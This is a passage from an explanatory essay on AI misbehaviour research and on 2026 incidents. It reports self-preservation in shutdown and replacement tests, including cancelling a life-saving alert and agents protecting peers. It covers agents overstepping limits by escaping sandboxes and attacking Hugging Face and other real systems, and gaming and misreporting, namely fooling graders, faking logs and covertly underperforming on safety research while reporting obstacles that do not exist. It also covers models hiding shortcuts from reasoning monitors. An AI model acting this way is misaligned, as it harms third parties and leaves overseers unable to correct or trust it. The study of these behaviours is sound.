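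In the most extreme test, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. The model could cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him. According to News Ghana, the models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 94% of cases. Only Claude Sonnet 3.7 consistently accepted replacement.

These scenarios are contrived, as critics say. A real employee facing replacement would rarely have both proof of a manager's affair and control over the manager's oxygen alarm. However, Anthropic presented the experiment as a stress test, which can show how models behave under extreme conditions but not how often those conditions will occur. The test was informative because so many models from different companies failed it. It also showed that general training in good behaviour did not reliably carry over to situations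 that the training's designers had not anticipated.

### The comparison with ape language

In July 2025, Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute published the most thorough criticism of these experiments. They compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

Those attempts had seemed to succeed. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water" and "bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day act as an interpreter in the jungle. But when Terrace recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange over and over. The evidence fitted a simpler explanation, that the animals signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted.

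Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of scheming. Researchers who expect a dramatic result publish striking anecdotes, often without a control condition to show how models behave when the supposed cause is absent. They describe the behaviour in terms of what a model wants or intends, and do not say in advance what a more mundane explanation would predict. Summerfield and colleagues argue that these methods were too weak to support strong claims either way about whether models can scheme, and they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

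The criticism applies most strongly to excerpts from models' written reasoning and to Opus 4's log entry about weapons, which are anecdotes. It applies less to Palisade, which reported counts and varied its instructions. Like Terrace's recordings of Nim, Palisade's and DeepMind's variations revealed a cue in the experiment that produced much of the behaviour. Here, though, the cue did not explain everything, since Grok 4 kept resisting shutdown after Palisade clarified the instructions.

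The critics also wanted a clearer theory, and one already exists for shutdown. Elliott Thornley imagines an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, press it, or prevent people from pressing it. He proved that, under six assumptions about the agent's preferences, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably prevent people from pressing it. An agent with a settled preference for staying on should therefore resist shutdown regardless of how people announce it, unless the announcement changes what the agent expects to happen. Grok 4's rate of resisting shutdown ranged from 2% to 97% depending on the wording and position of an instruction. That looks much more like a model weighing competing instructions than one with a settled preference.

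### Agents that protect other agents

By 2026, researchers were using control conditions more often. At the end of March, computer scientists at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses described a new behaviour they called "peer preservation". Fortune (2026) reported that leading models would deceive people, steal data and commit sabotage to stop somebody from turning off another AI model. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing human patterns of protecting others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026).

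*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a controlled experiment with four models. Each model made decisions about its own shutdown, with or without information about a fellow model, and about the fellow model's shutdown. Mentioning the fellow model raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%, differences far too large to be due to chance. The study sorts the four models' reactions into three profiles, one of which is full compliance.

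The largest of these studies came from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford in September. Citing the German technology site Golem.de, etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that agents built on 17 models sabotaged the shutdown of another agent in 38.3% of runs. The figure was 8.4% in the control runs, so the threat to a partner does not explain all of the sabotage.

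The study also removed the explanation that fits Palisade's results best. The researchers gave the agents no task that the shutdown would interrupt, and only told them to explore their surroundings. The agents therefore could not have been protecting unfinished work. Several changes affected how often they interfered:

- Sabotage became more common when more agents took part and when the shutdown seemed more final.
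- It became less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger.
- Forbidding it helped only partly.
- Presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably.
- Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped it almost completely.

The last result suggests that most agents in commercial use, which have work to do, would rarely behave like this. But the sabotage returned when the agents' task itself triggered the shutdown. An AI system that has to supervise other AI systems and stop them if they misbehave is in the same situation. Developers increasingly rely on such supervision because people can't check everything agents do.

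Models that were imitating stories about people would also be expected to respond to finality and companionship. If that explains the behaviour, it is less like a plan and would be easier to avoid by describing shutdowns in duller terms. The sabotage would still not be harmless, because it would still prevent the shutdown.

Some coverage of the study shows why Summerfield and colleagues worried about lurid reporting. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's interview with one of the researchers, *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026), claimed in its headline that AI agents sabotage their own shutdown and speak of murder, and in its introduction that 38% of agents did so. The figure is a share of runs rather than of agents, and the agents were protecting somebody else rather than themselves.

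### Sabotage tests at Google and the AI Security Institute

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, used a scenario closer to real work. It placed four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, in the simulated job of a research assistant at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. It separately examined whether the models could tell a test from real use.

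Google DeepMind found that recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports sabotage in up to 8% of cases when an automated auditor searched for weaknesses. Much of the sabotage came from role-playing, as Gemini models that recognised a scenario as fictional tended to play along and sometimes took the part of a misaligned AI. Most of the rest came from pursuing a goal too eagerly and ignoring unstated limits, a tendency that seemed stronger in more capable models.

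*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that sabotage became less common when DeepMind removed phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the prompt. It also reports that suspicion of a test sometimes made a model more careful, but at other times the model concluded that "this is a test of my deception capabilities that I should pass". A reader who pointed out both findings in a comment asked how much of the measured sabotage depends on trigger phrases like those DeepMind removed. Even if most of it does, the problem would remain, because companies that sell AI agents often describe them as powerful in their prompts.

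Google's newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google built to elicit such sabotage, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). This is better evidence than a clean record on ordinary tasks, because the tests gave the model a reason to interfere.

But Argon was also much more aware of being tested than Google's earlier models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. He quotes Argon rejecting a deceptive action because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A model that refrains for this reason might behave differently when it doesn't think it is being studied. Mowshowitz also reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. This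 suggests that Argon behaved well in the tests more because it was inclined to than because it was unable to do otherwise, so the case for trusting it depends on whether that inclination holds outside the tests.

### Sandbox escape in Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models

Anthropic's newest staged test, Siren, measures how often a model will leave a sandbox if it can, which is a milder kind of escape. The company wanted to know this after a summer in which agents had left their test environments without anyone planning it. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026), O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, each with something outside it that would help the model finish its task.

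*Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested whether its AI agents would escape, using more than 1,700 scenarios based on 26 sandboxes. Each sandbox was inside a second one, so an agent that got out could do no real damage. Some prompts stressed urgency or told the agent to search thoroughly, but none gave it permission to leave. Some tasks could not be finished without leaving. The researchers switched off the safeguards normally in Anthropic's products to measure the model's own behaviour.

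Four recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, looked or tried to reach outside their sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Anthropic calls this misaligned use, meaning use that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The higher range is a poor measure of dangerous escape, because a model that looks at a file outside its sandbox may just be trying to find the boundary. Neither range measures self-exfiltration, because none of the scenarios required a model to copy its own weights.

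Two slightly older models did much worse, with misaligned use at rates of 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but says this doesn't fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case of misuse, in which the agent was convinced that its task permitted what it was doing. The researchers took this to mean that the model was putting the task ahead of security, which is also the leading explanation for Palisade's 2025 results.

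Clear rules again reduced escapes. When the researchers described the sandbox in the system prompt and set out six rules, the models left it 68% to 96% less often. With the rules in place, the recent models left in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter. Providing a tool for reporting a flaw in the sandbox also reduced escapes, by 7 to 33 percentage points, perhaps because it gave the model a legitimate way to act on what it had found.

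Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit of thousands of simulated situations, some based on real incidents. It also says the model is much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries people give it, but acknowledges that the testing has limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low.

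Infobae notes that Anthropic does not present the Siren rates as estimates of what happens in real use. They could be too high, because the researchers built the scenarios to be tempting and because products have extra safeguards. They could also be too low if models behaved better because they suspected a test. The four recent models mentioned the possibility of a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The recent models also behaved better, and Anthropic can't tell whether suspicion made them more careful or training produced both traits. Comparing only the scenarios in which a model voiced no suspicion would help but not settle the question, because models do not always write down what influences them.

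## Incidents in which AI agents left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that AI agents under test had attacked real computer systems or real people. The attacks were not staged, and most happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers ask a model to break into a computer to learn what it could do for a criminal. The testers had switched off the filters, called classifiers, that normally block such work, because they would have hidden what the model could do.

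### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and tells it to use only that flaw to retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents without the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that its products have, in sandboxes with no direct internet access. The agents got out through an internal server that supplied them with software.

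In its technical report, OpenAI traces the incident to training in May. It had unintentionally given an agent no way to open the online files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet. The agent tried and failed to reach them by breaking through the server. Other agents soon began leaving one another notes on the server, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet. On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. After the server crashed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again early the next day.

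Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They used login credentials exposed online and flaws in the company's software. They ran commands on 41 of the processes that handle users' datasets, gained administrator access to one of the company's computer clusters, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the attack involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

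Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI realised only on 20 July, after a separate alert, that the intruders were probably its own agents. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the server as a message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Around 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

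The agents did not need to attack anyone to get the flags, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, but most of the agents seem to have gone into Hugging Face's systems looking for clues about how to fool the grader.

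The agents knew this was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR scanned about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none of them did.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found faked outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all of them small trials of the technique. OpenAI says none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But METR found the fakes in transcripts OpenAI supplied, so either the graders and monitors use different logs or OpenAI's statement is too strong.

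OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, but neither company has quantified the damage. OpenAI has also withheld details of how it trained the research model and how many agents it launched. METR's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

### Anthropic's cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Claude's task in each run was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding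 between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the environment. The classifiers and the usual monitoring were off, but the models had been through their normal safety training.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued, in two of them after reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.

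Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used. To open a registry account, the model needed an email address, which required a phone number, and it tried and failed to find the money to buy one. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

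An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own when it found evidence that the company was unrelated to the test.

Anthropic found all three cases on 24 July and told the victims three days later. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic has not named the victims and, to protect them, released only one of the transcripts. *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems*, an article on the trade site 0dev, reports a further case from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reached real systems through another misconfigured sandbox. If so, Anthropic's first count was incomplete. According to Hexnode, a software company, OpenAI disclosed a similar case on 4 August, in which one of its models exploited a real website from a misconfigured test.

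### The AI Security Institute's case

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

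In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it and replaced the code with a new version, claiming to have corrected a mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Other agents later found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

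AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only an alert human prevented it. AISI does not know when the agent understood that its targets were real. iTnews quotes the agent concluding that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent then seems to have treated the developers as characters in the test anyway.

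### Cases outside hacking tests

OpenAI's agents also broke restrictions when nobody had asked them to attack anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, says that the company had suspended internal use of a model built for long tasks because it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the model had left a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had been competing to train a small language model as fast as possible, and it left the sandbox to submit its result. According to OpenAI, on another occasion the model worked around an automated scanner and told the user it had done so.

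Another case became public only because outsiders found it. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The company promised rules for reporting such behaviour in future.

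### Which lines the agents crossed

The table compares the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases with the behaviours that red lines and tripwires most often name.

| Case | Replicated | Copied out its weights | Evaded shutdown | Carried out a cyberattack | Deceived its overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | None reported | None reported | None reported | Yes | Tried to fool an automated grader |
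| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | No | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic's test) | No | No | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| Anthropic's research model | No | No | None reported | Yes, then stopped | None reported |
| AISI's agents | None reported | None reported | None reported | Tried; the most serious attempts failed | Tried to fool outsiders |

No agent crossed the red lines for replication or self-exfiltration. The closest case to replication was at OpenAI, where the agent that had founded the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent then directed hundreds of others. Neither agent had replicated, because OpenAI had started both, but the project continued after the run that began it had ended, even though no weights were copied.

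**Shutdown evasion.** Instead of evading shutdown, some of OpenAI's agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own chances, because the results would help the rest of the group. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of those still running waited or reported the loss to the board. METR did not look closely at how the runs ended, so this is weaker evidence than a test would be.

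**Cyberattack.** The Beijing statement forbids systems that are *able* to independently carry out attacks causing serious financial loss or similar harm. Nobody has shown a serious loss in any of these cases. But one agent inside Hugging Face's systems held a key that could have restarted or deleted running servers, and decided not to use the key for ethical reasons. If the line concerns ability, as its wording suggests, OpenAI's agents crossed it. The Claude models used only basic techniques against weakly protected targets, so their cases are less clear.

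**Deception.** This red line covers systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about the other dangers. The agents in ExploitGym mostly tried to deceive a grading program, and METR found very little reasoning about evading human reviewers. If they had succeeded, though, OpenAI would have overestimated their ability to exploit programs. The drafters were presumably thinking of systems that hide their abilities, and the wording doesn't settle whether exaggerating them also counts. AISI's agent lied to strangers, which this red line doesn't cover.

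The red line on power seeking, which few companies have adopted, fits the Hugging Face case best. It forbids actions that "unduly" increase a system's power. OpenAI had authorised each agent to attack one program, but its staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made for themselves.

It is unclear whether California's SB 53 would require the same case to be reported. The law's duty to report deception exempts only evaluations designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exemption does not rule out a duty to report. But the deception must also get around the developer's monitoring and show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it is less clear whether trying to fool a grader meets either condition.

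### Failures of test design, or the predicted danger?

One reading, shared by Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, is that the agents did what their testers had asked, in badly built tests. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he calls the OpenAI case more a story about containment than about an attacker, and argues that long-established security practice still decides the outcome. Anthropic says much the same of its own three cases. It had told Claude to attack, told it wrongly that everything it could reach was simulated, and left it a way out of the test environment.

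OpenAI's figures also support this interpretation. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own evaluations. These tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that agents started looking for a way out of the test environment when they could not solve a task as intended. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and software that customers get.

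The other reading is that people worried about AI have been predicting agents that cross boundaries to finish a task. They argue that access, allies and computing power help with almost any aim, including a good mark in a test, so an agent could seek them without having a purpose of its own. A moderator commented on LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, that the events had been predicted in outline long before but were still terrifying. OpenAI itself describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

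The best evidence for this reading comes from before the hacking tests. The agent that first tried to break through OpenAI's server had been asked to fill in a spreadsheet. In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took full control of the machine to change the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run. Agents learned the habit on office tasks, so the design of a hacking test can't be the cause. AISI likewise reports that impossible tasks explain only part of what it saw, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

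OpenAI repaired its badly configured server on 5 and 6 July, but agents found a new way through within about a day of the tests resuming. This suggests that bad configuration wasn't the whole problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The two readings suit different cases. The case of Anthropic's research model is close to a pure test failure, because the model stopped when it understood where it was. The Record notes that Anthropic's models went through a path that somebody had left open, while OpenAI's exploited a previously unknown flaw to make one. The Hugging Face case fits the prediction much better, because the agents knew they were out of bounds, kept going and recruited others. The cases of Opus 4.7 and AISI's agent fall in between, because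 both had good reason to suspect that their victims were real.

Even the Hugging Face agents match only part of the prediction. They were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in their reasoning suggests a plan beyond that. They also showed some restraint. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. Two weeks later, AISI's agent committed a far more serious act of social engineering against a stranger, so such restraint is unreliable.

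### What the incidents cannot show

None of these reports gives a usable rate for how often agents leave their test environments. Agents went out of bounds in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8%, and in 6 of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or 0.004%. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, although both sets of runs included Mythos 5. Most of the gap is probably due to the set-up, because every AISI agent had internet access and most of Anthropic's presumably had no open path to it. The AISI rate also differed between models. Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts, so it went out of bounds in about one in five. Those runs were also not independent, because later agents picked up what earlier ones had left.

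The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack depends even more on which agents are counted. METR says that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If that means 20,000, 3.5% joined the attack, and if it means 90,000, fewer than 1% did. But among 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack, more than 90% took part. The lower percentages include agents that never found the board, and their absence from the attack is little evidence of what they would have done if they had found it.

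The public cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Anthropic looked for incidents only because OpenAI had been caught, and the victims of Anthropic's incidents had noticed nothing. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki incident until outsiders wrote about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, points out that OpenAI learned of some escapes because the models left their sandboxes to report that they had finished their work. A model that left for another reason would have had no reason to report it.

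Most of what is known comes from the organisations whose agents misbehaved, and they may have been selective in what they emphasised. For example, Anthropic's claim that its newest model behaved best rests on one run of one test, and Anthropic says it would need more testing to be confident. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to advertise how powerful the models were. That seems less likely, and it is hard to believe of the Hugging Face case, because the victim detected and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew about it.

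METR's investigation is the main outside check, but it had limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the seven questions with METR, and could remove anything that was not already public. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls. It could not question the research model. METR had too much text to read itself, so it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case failed to state plainly that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR did not catch Sol lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

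## How much such an observation should change a belief

Under the rules of probability, a sceptic and a concerned person can both accept every fact in the 2026 incident reports, reason correctly, and still disagree more than they did before.

### Updating by odds

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. When someone learns of an observation, the rule is

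new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds turns them back into a probability.

Consider the claim that AI agents will cause a catastrophe if developers carry on as they are. Call a world dangerous if the claim is true and safe if it is false. Suppose an agent does something that is three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one.

| | Sceptic | Concerned person |
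|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.1% | 20% |
| Old odds | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| New odds (× 3) | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| New probability | 0.3% | 43% |

The gap between their estimates grew from about 20 percentage points to about 43. Both tripled their odds, so they gave the evidence the same weight. Someone who compared only percentage points would wrongly conclude that the sceptic had ignored the evidence.

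To reach the concerned person's starting point of 20%, the sceptic would need a likelihood ratio of about 250 (odds of 0.25 / 0.001). Five independent observations, each with a ratio of 3, would almost be enough, since 3⁵ = 243. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face do not count as 700 independent observations, because they were reading the same message board. A single observation could have a ratio of 250 only if its probability in a safe world were 0.4% or less, because its probability in a dangerous world cannot exceed 100%. Sceptics who remain unmoved by one bad test result may therefore be updating correctly.

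They may also disagree with people who are concerned about the ratio. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, describes two experiments that suggest very different ratios for cheating on tests. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became generally immoral, recommending theft and violence as ways to make money. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on the worst-designed training tasks they could find. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated in a replica of the conditions behind the Hugging Face attack. But it still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, and it refused to escape to the open internet.

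If bad habits spread as they did in the first experiment, an agent that breaks into a company to pass a test is likely to be dangerous elsewhere. If they stay confined to tests, as in the second, the break-in could be almost as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one, and the ratio would be close to 1. The second experiment is closer to what happened in July 2026, which favours the sceptics. However, the researchers could get Hacker Opus to do the things it had refused to do by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible, and an agent at work might also come to believe it is being graded.

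### When the sign does not appear

The absence of a sign is also evidence. Suppose the probability that an agent is caught copying out its weights by a given date is 60% in a dangerous world and 20% in a safe one. The probability that no agent is caught by then is therefore 40% in the dangerous world and 80% in the safe one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If the date passes without an agent being caught, the concerned person's odds fall from 0.25 to 0.125, and their probability falls from 20% to 11%.

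Now suppose dangerous systems tend to hide such behaviour, so the sign would have only a 25% chance of appearing in a dangerous world. The ratio for its absence is then 75% / 80% = 0.94, and the concerned person's estimate falls only from 20% to 19%.

This looks like a way to make the concerned view impossible to refute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, make that charge in the title of their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complain that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect.

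If dangerous systems hide the sign, both its appearance and its absence become weaker evidence. Suppose hiding leaves the sign with a 25% chance of appearing in a dangerous system and a 20% chance in a safe one. The ratio is then only 1.25, and seeing the sign would raise the concerned person's estimate from 20% to 24%, not to 43%. Nobody can consistently treat a caught agent as strong evidence of danger and a long run without one as no evidence at all. In the first example, the sign has a 28% chance of appearing, and the average of the two possible results, weighted by their chances, is the original 20% (0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%). Someone who expects to become more worried whatever happens should therefore already be more worried.

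On the concerned view, less skilled systems should also make clumsy attempts at deception before dangerous ones arrive, because hiding takes skill. Several years of tests in which no model ever tried to deceive anyone would therefore have been real evidence against the view. But this evidence would mostly help decide between the concerned view and the view that AI systems will remain passive tools. Sceptics who also expect agents to scheme clumsily, but think people will fix the problem, make many of the same predictions as the concerned until late on. Earlier observations therefore cannot do much to decide between these two views, which is as much a problem for the sceptics' view as for the concerned one.

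### How signs can disappear

Researchers can test whether systems hide warning signs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run in which the model was in effect penalised for what it wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the features of the model's solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored only the words would have thought that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

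Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning and never mistakes an honest solution for a shortcut. At the start of the run, it was about 9 times as likely to leave an honest solution unflagged as a shortcut (100 / 11.2). By the end it was only 2.7 times as likely (100 / 36.4), so an unflagged transcript was much weaker evidence of an honest solution. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was not part of any model that Google released, and the company says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that it avoids training models directly against its monitors.

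No model had to plan this concealment, because the training rewarded reasoning that did not mention shortcuts. To hide something deliberately, a model would need more control over its reasoning. In a study by OpenAI and several universities, researchers told 13 models to change how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. That is good evidence against deliberate hiding in those models' reasoning. But Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at controlling its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist.

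Training can also make signs easier to see. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to admit when a hint had influenced its answer, then trained it on tasks that rewarded it for exploiting such hints. Afterwards, 6% of its responses exploited a hint without saying so, compared with 88% for a model trained without the first step. If a model trained this way didn't mention a hint, its developer could be more confident that it hadn't exploited one, at least on similar tasks.

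A model can pass a behavioral test simply because the test leaves out the situations in which it would misbehave. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe. It has since added a hacking task that cannot be solved within the rules. If misaligned models are likely to fail this task, passing it will be better evidence of safety than passing the old audits was.

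### Changing a side assumption

To predict what an agent will do in a test from the claim that AI is dangerous, one must also assume that the agent is able to misbehave, has something to gain from it and does not suspect a test. If the prediction fails, one of these assumptions may be wrong instead of the main claim, a difficulty known as the Duhem–Quine problem.

Researchers noticed, for example, that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, reports that it completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were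 described as capabilities work. Its written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do badly.

Nate Soares saw this as the kind of surprise that shows developers do not understand what is happening inside their models. Marcus Williams preferred a simpler explanation, that the model finds the tasks dubious but avoids refusing openly. The two percentages fit both a model that is undermining safety research and one with misplaced scruples, so each side can keep its view. Testing Astra on tasks that look dubious but have nothing to do with AI safety could help separate the two explanations, because it should underperform on those tasks too if scruples are the cause.

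Changing a side assumption instead of the theory is often right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where their calculations had put it. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. They never found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

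The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists should be allowed to protect a theory's core in this way, and others should judge the results over time. He called a research programme progressive if the changes led to new predictions and some of them came true, and degenerating if its defenders only explained away failures after the fact.

Sceptics attributed Palisade's shutdown results to unclear instructions. This was a progressive change because it implied that clearer wording would end the resistance, and in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's follow-up it did. Blaming bad test design for every incident would be degenerating unless sceptics also said which tests they would accept. People concerned about AI risk often say that a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. This is legitimate if they also predict that the model will behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, and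 accept the result if the prediction fails.

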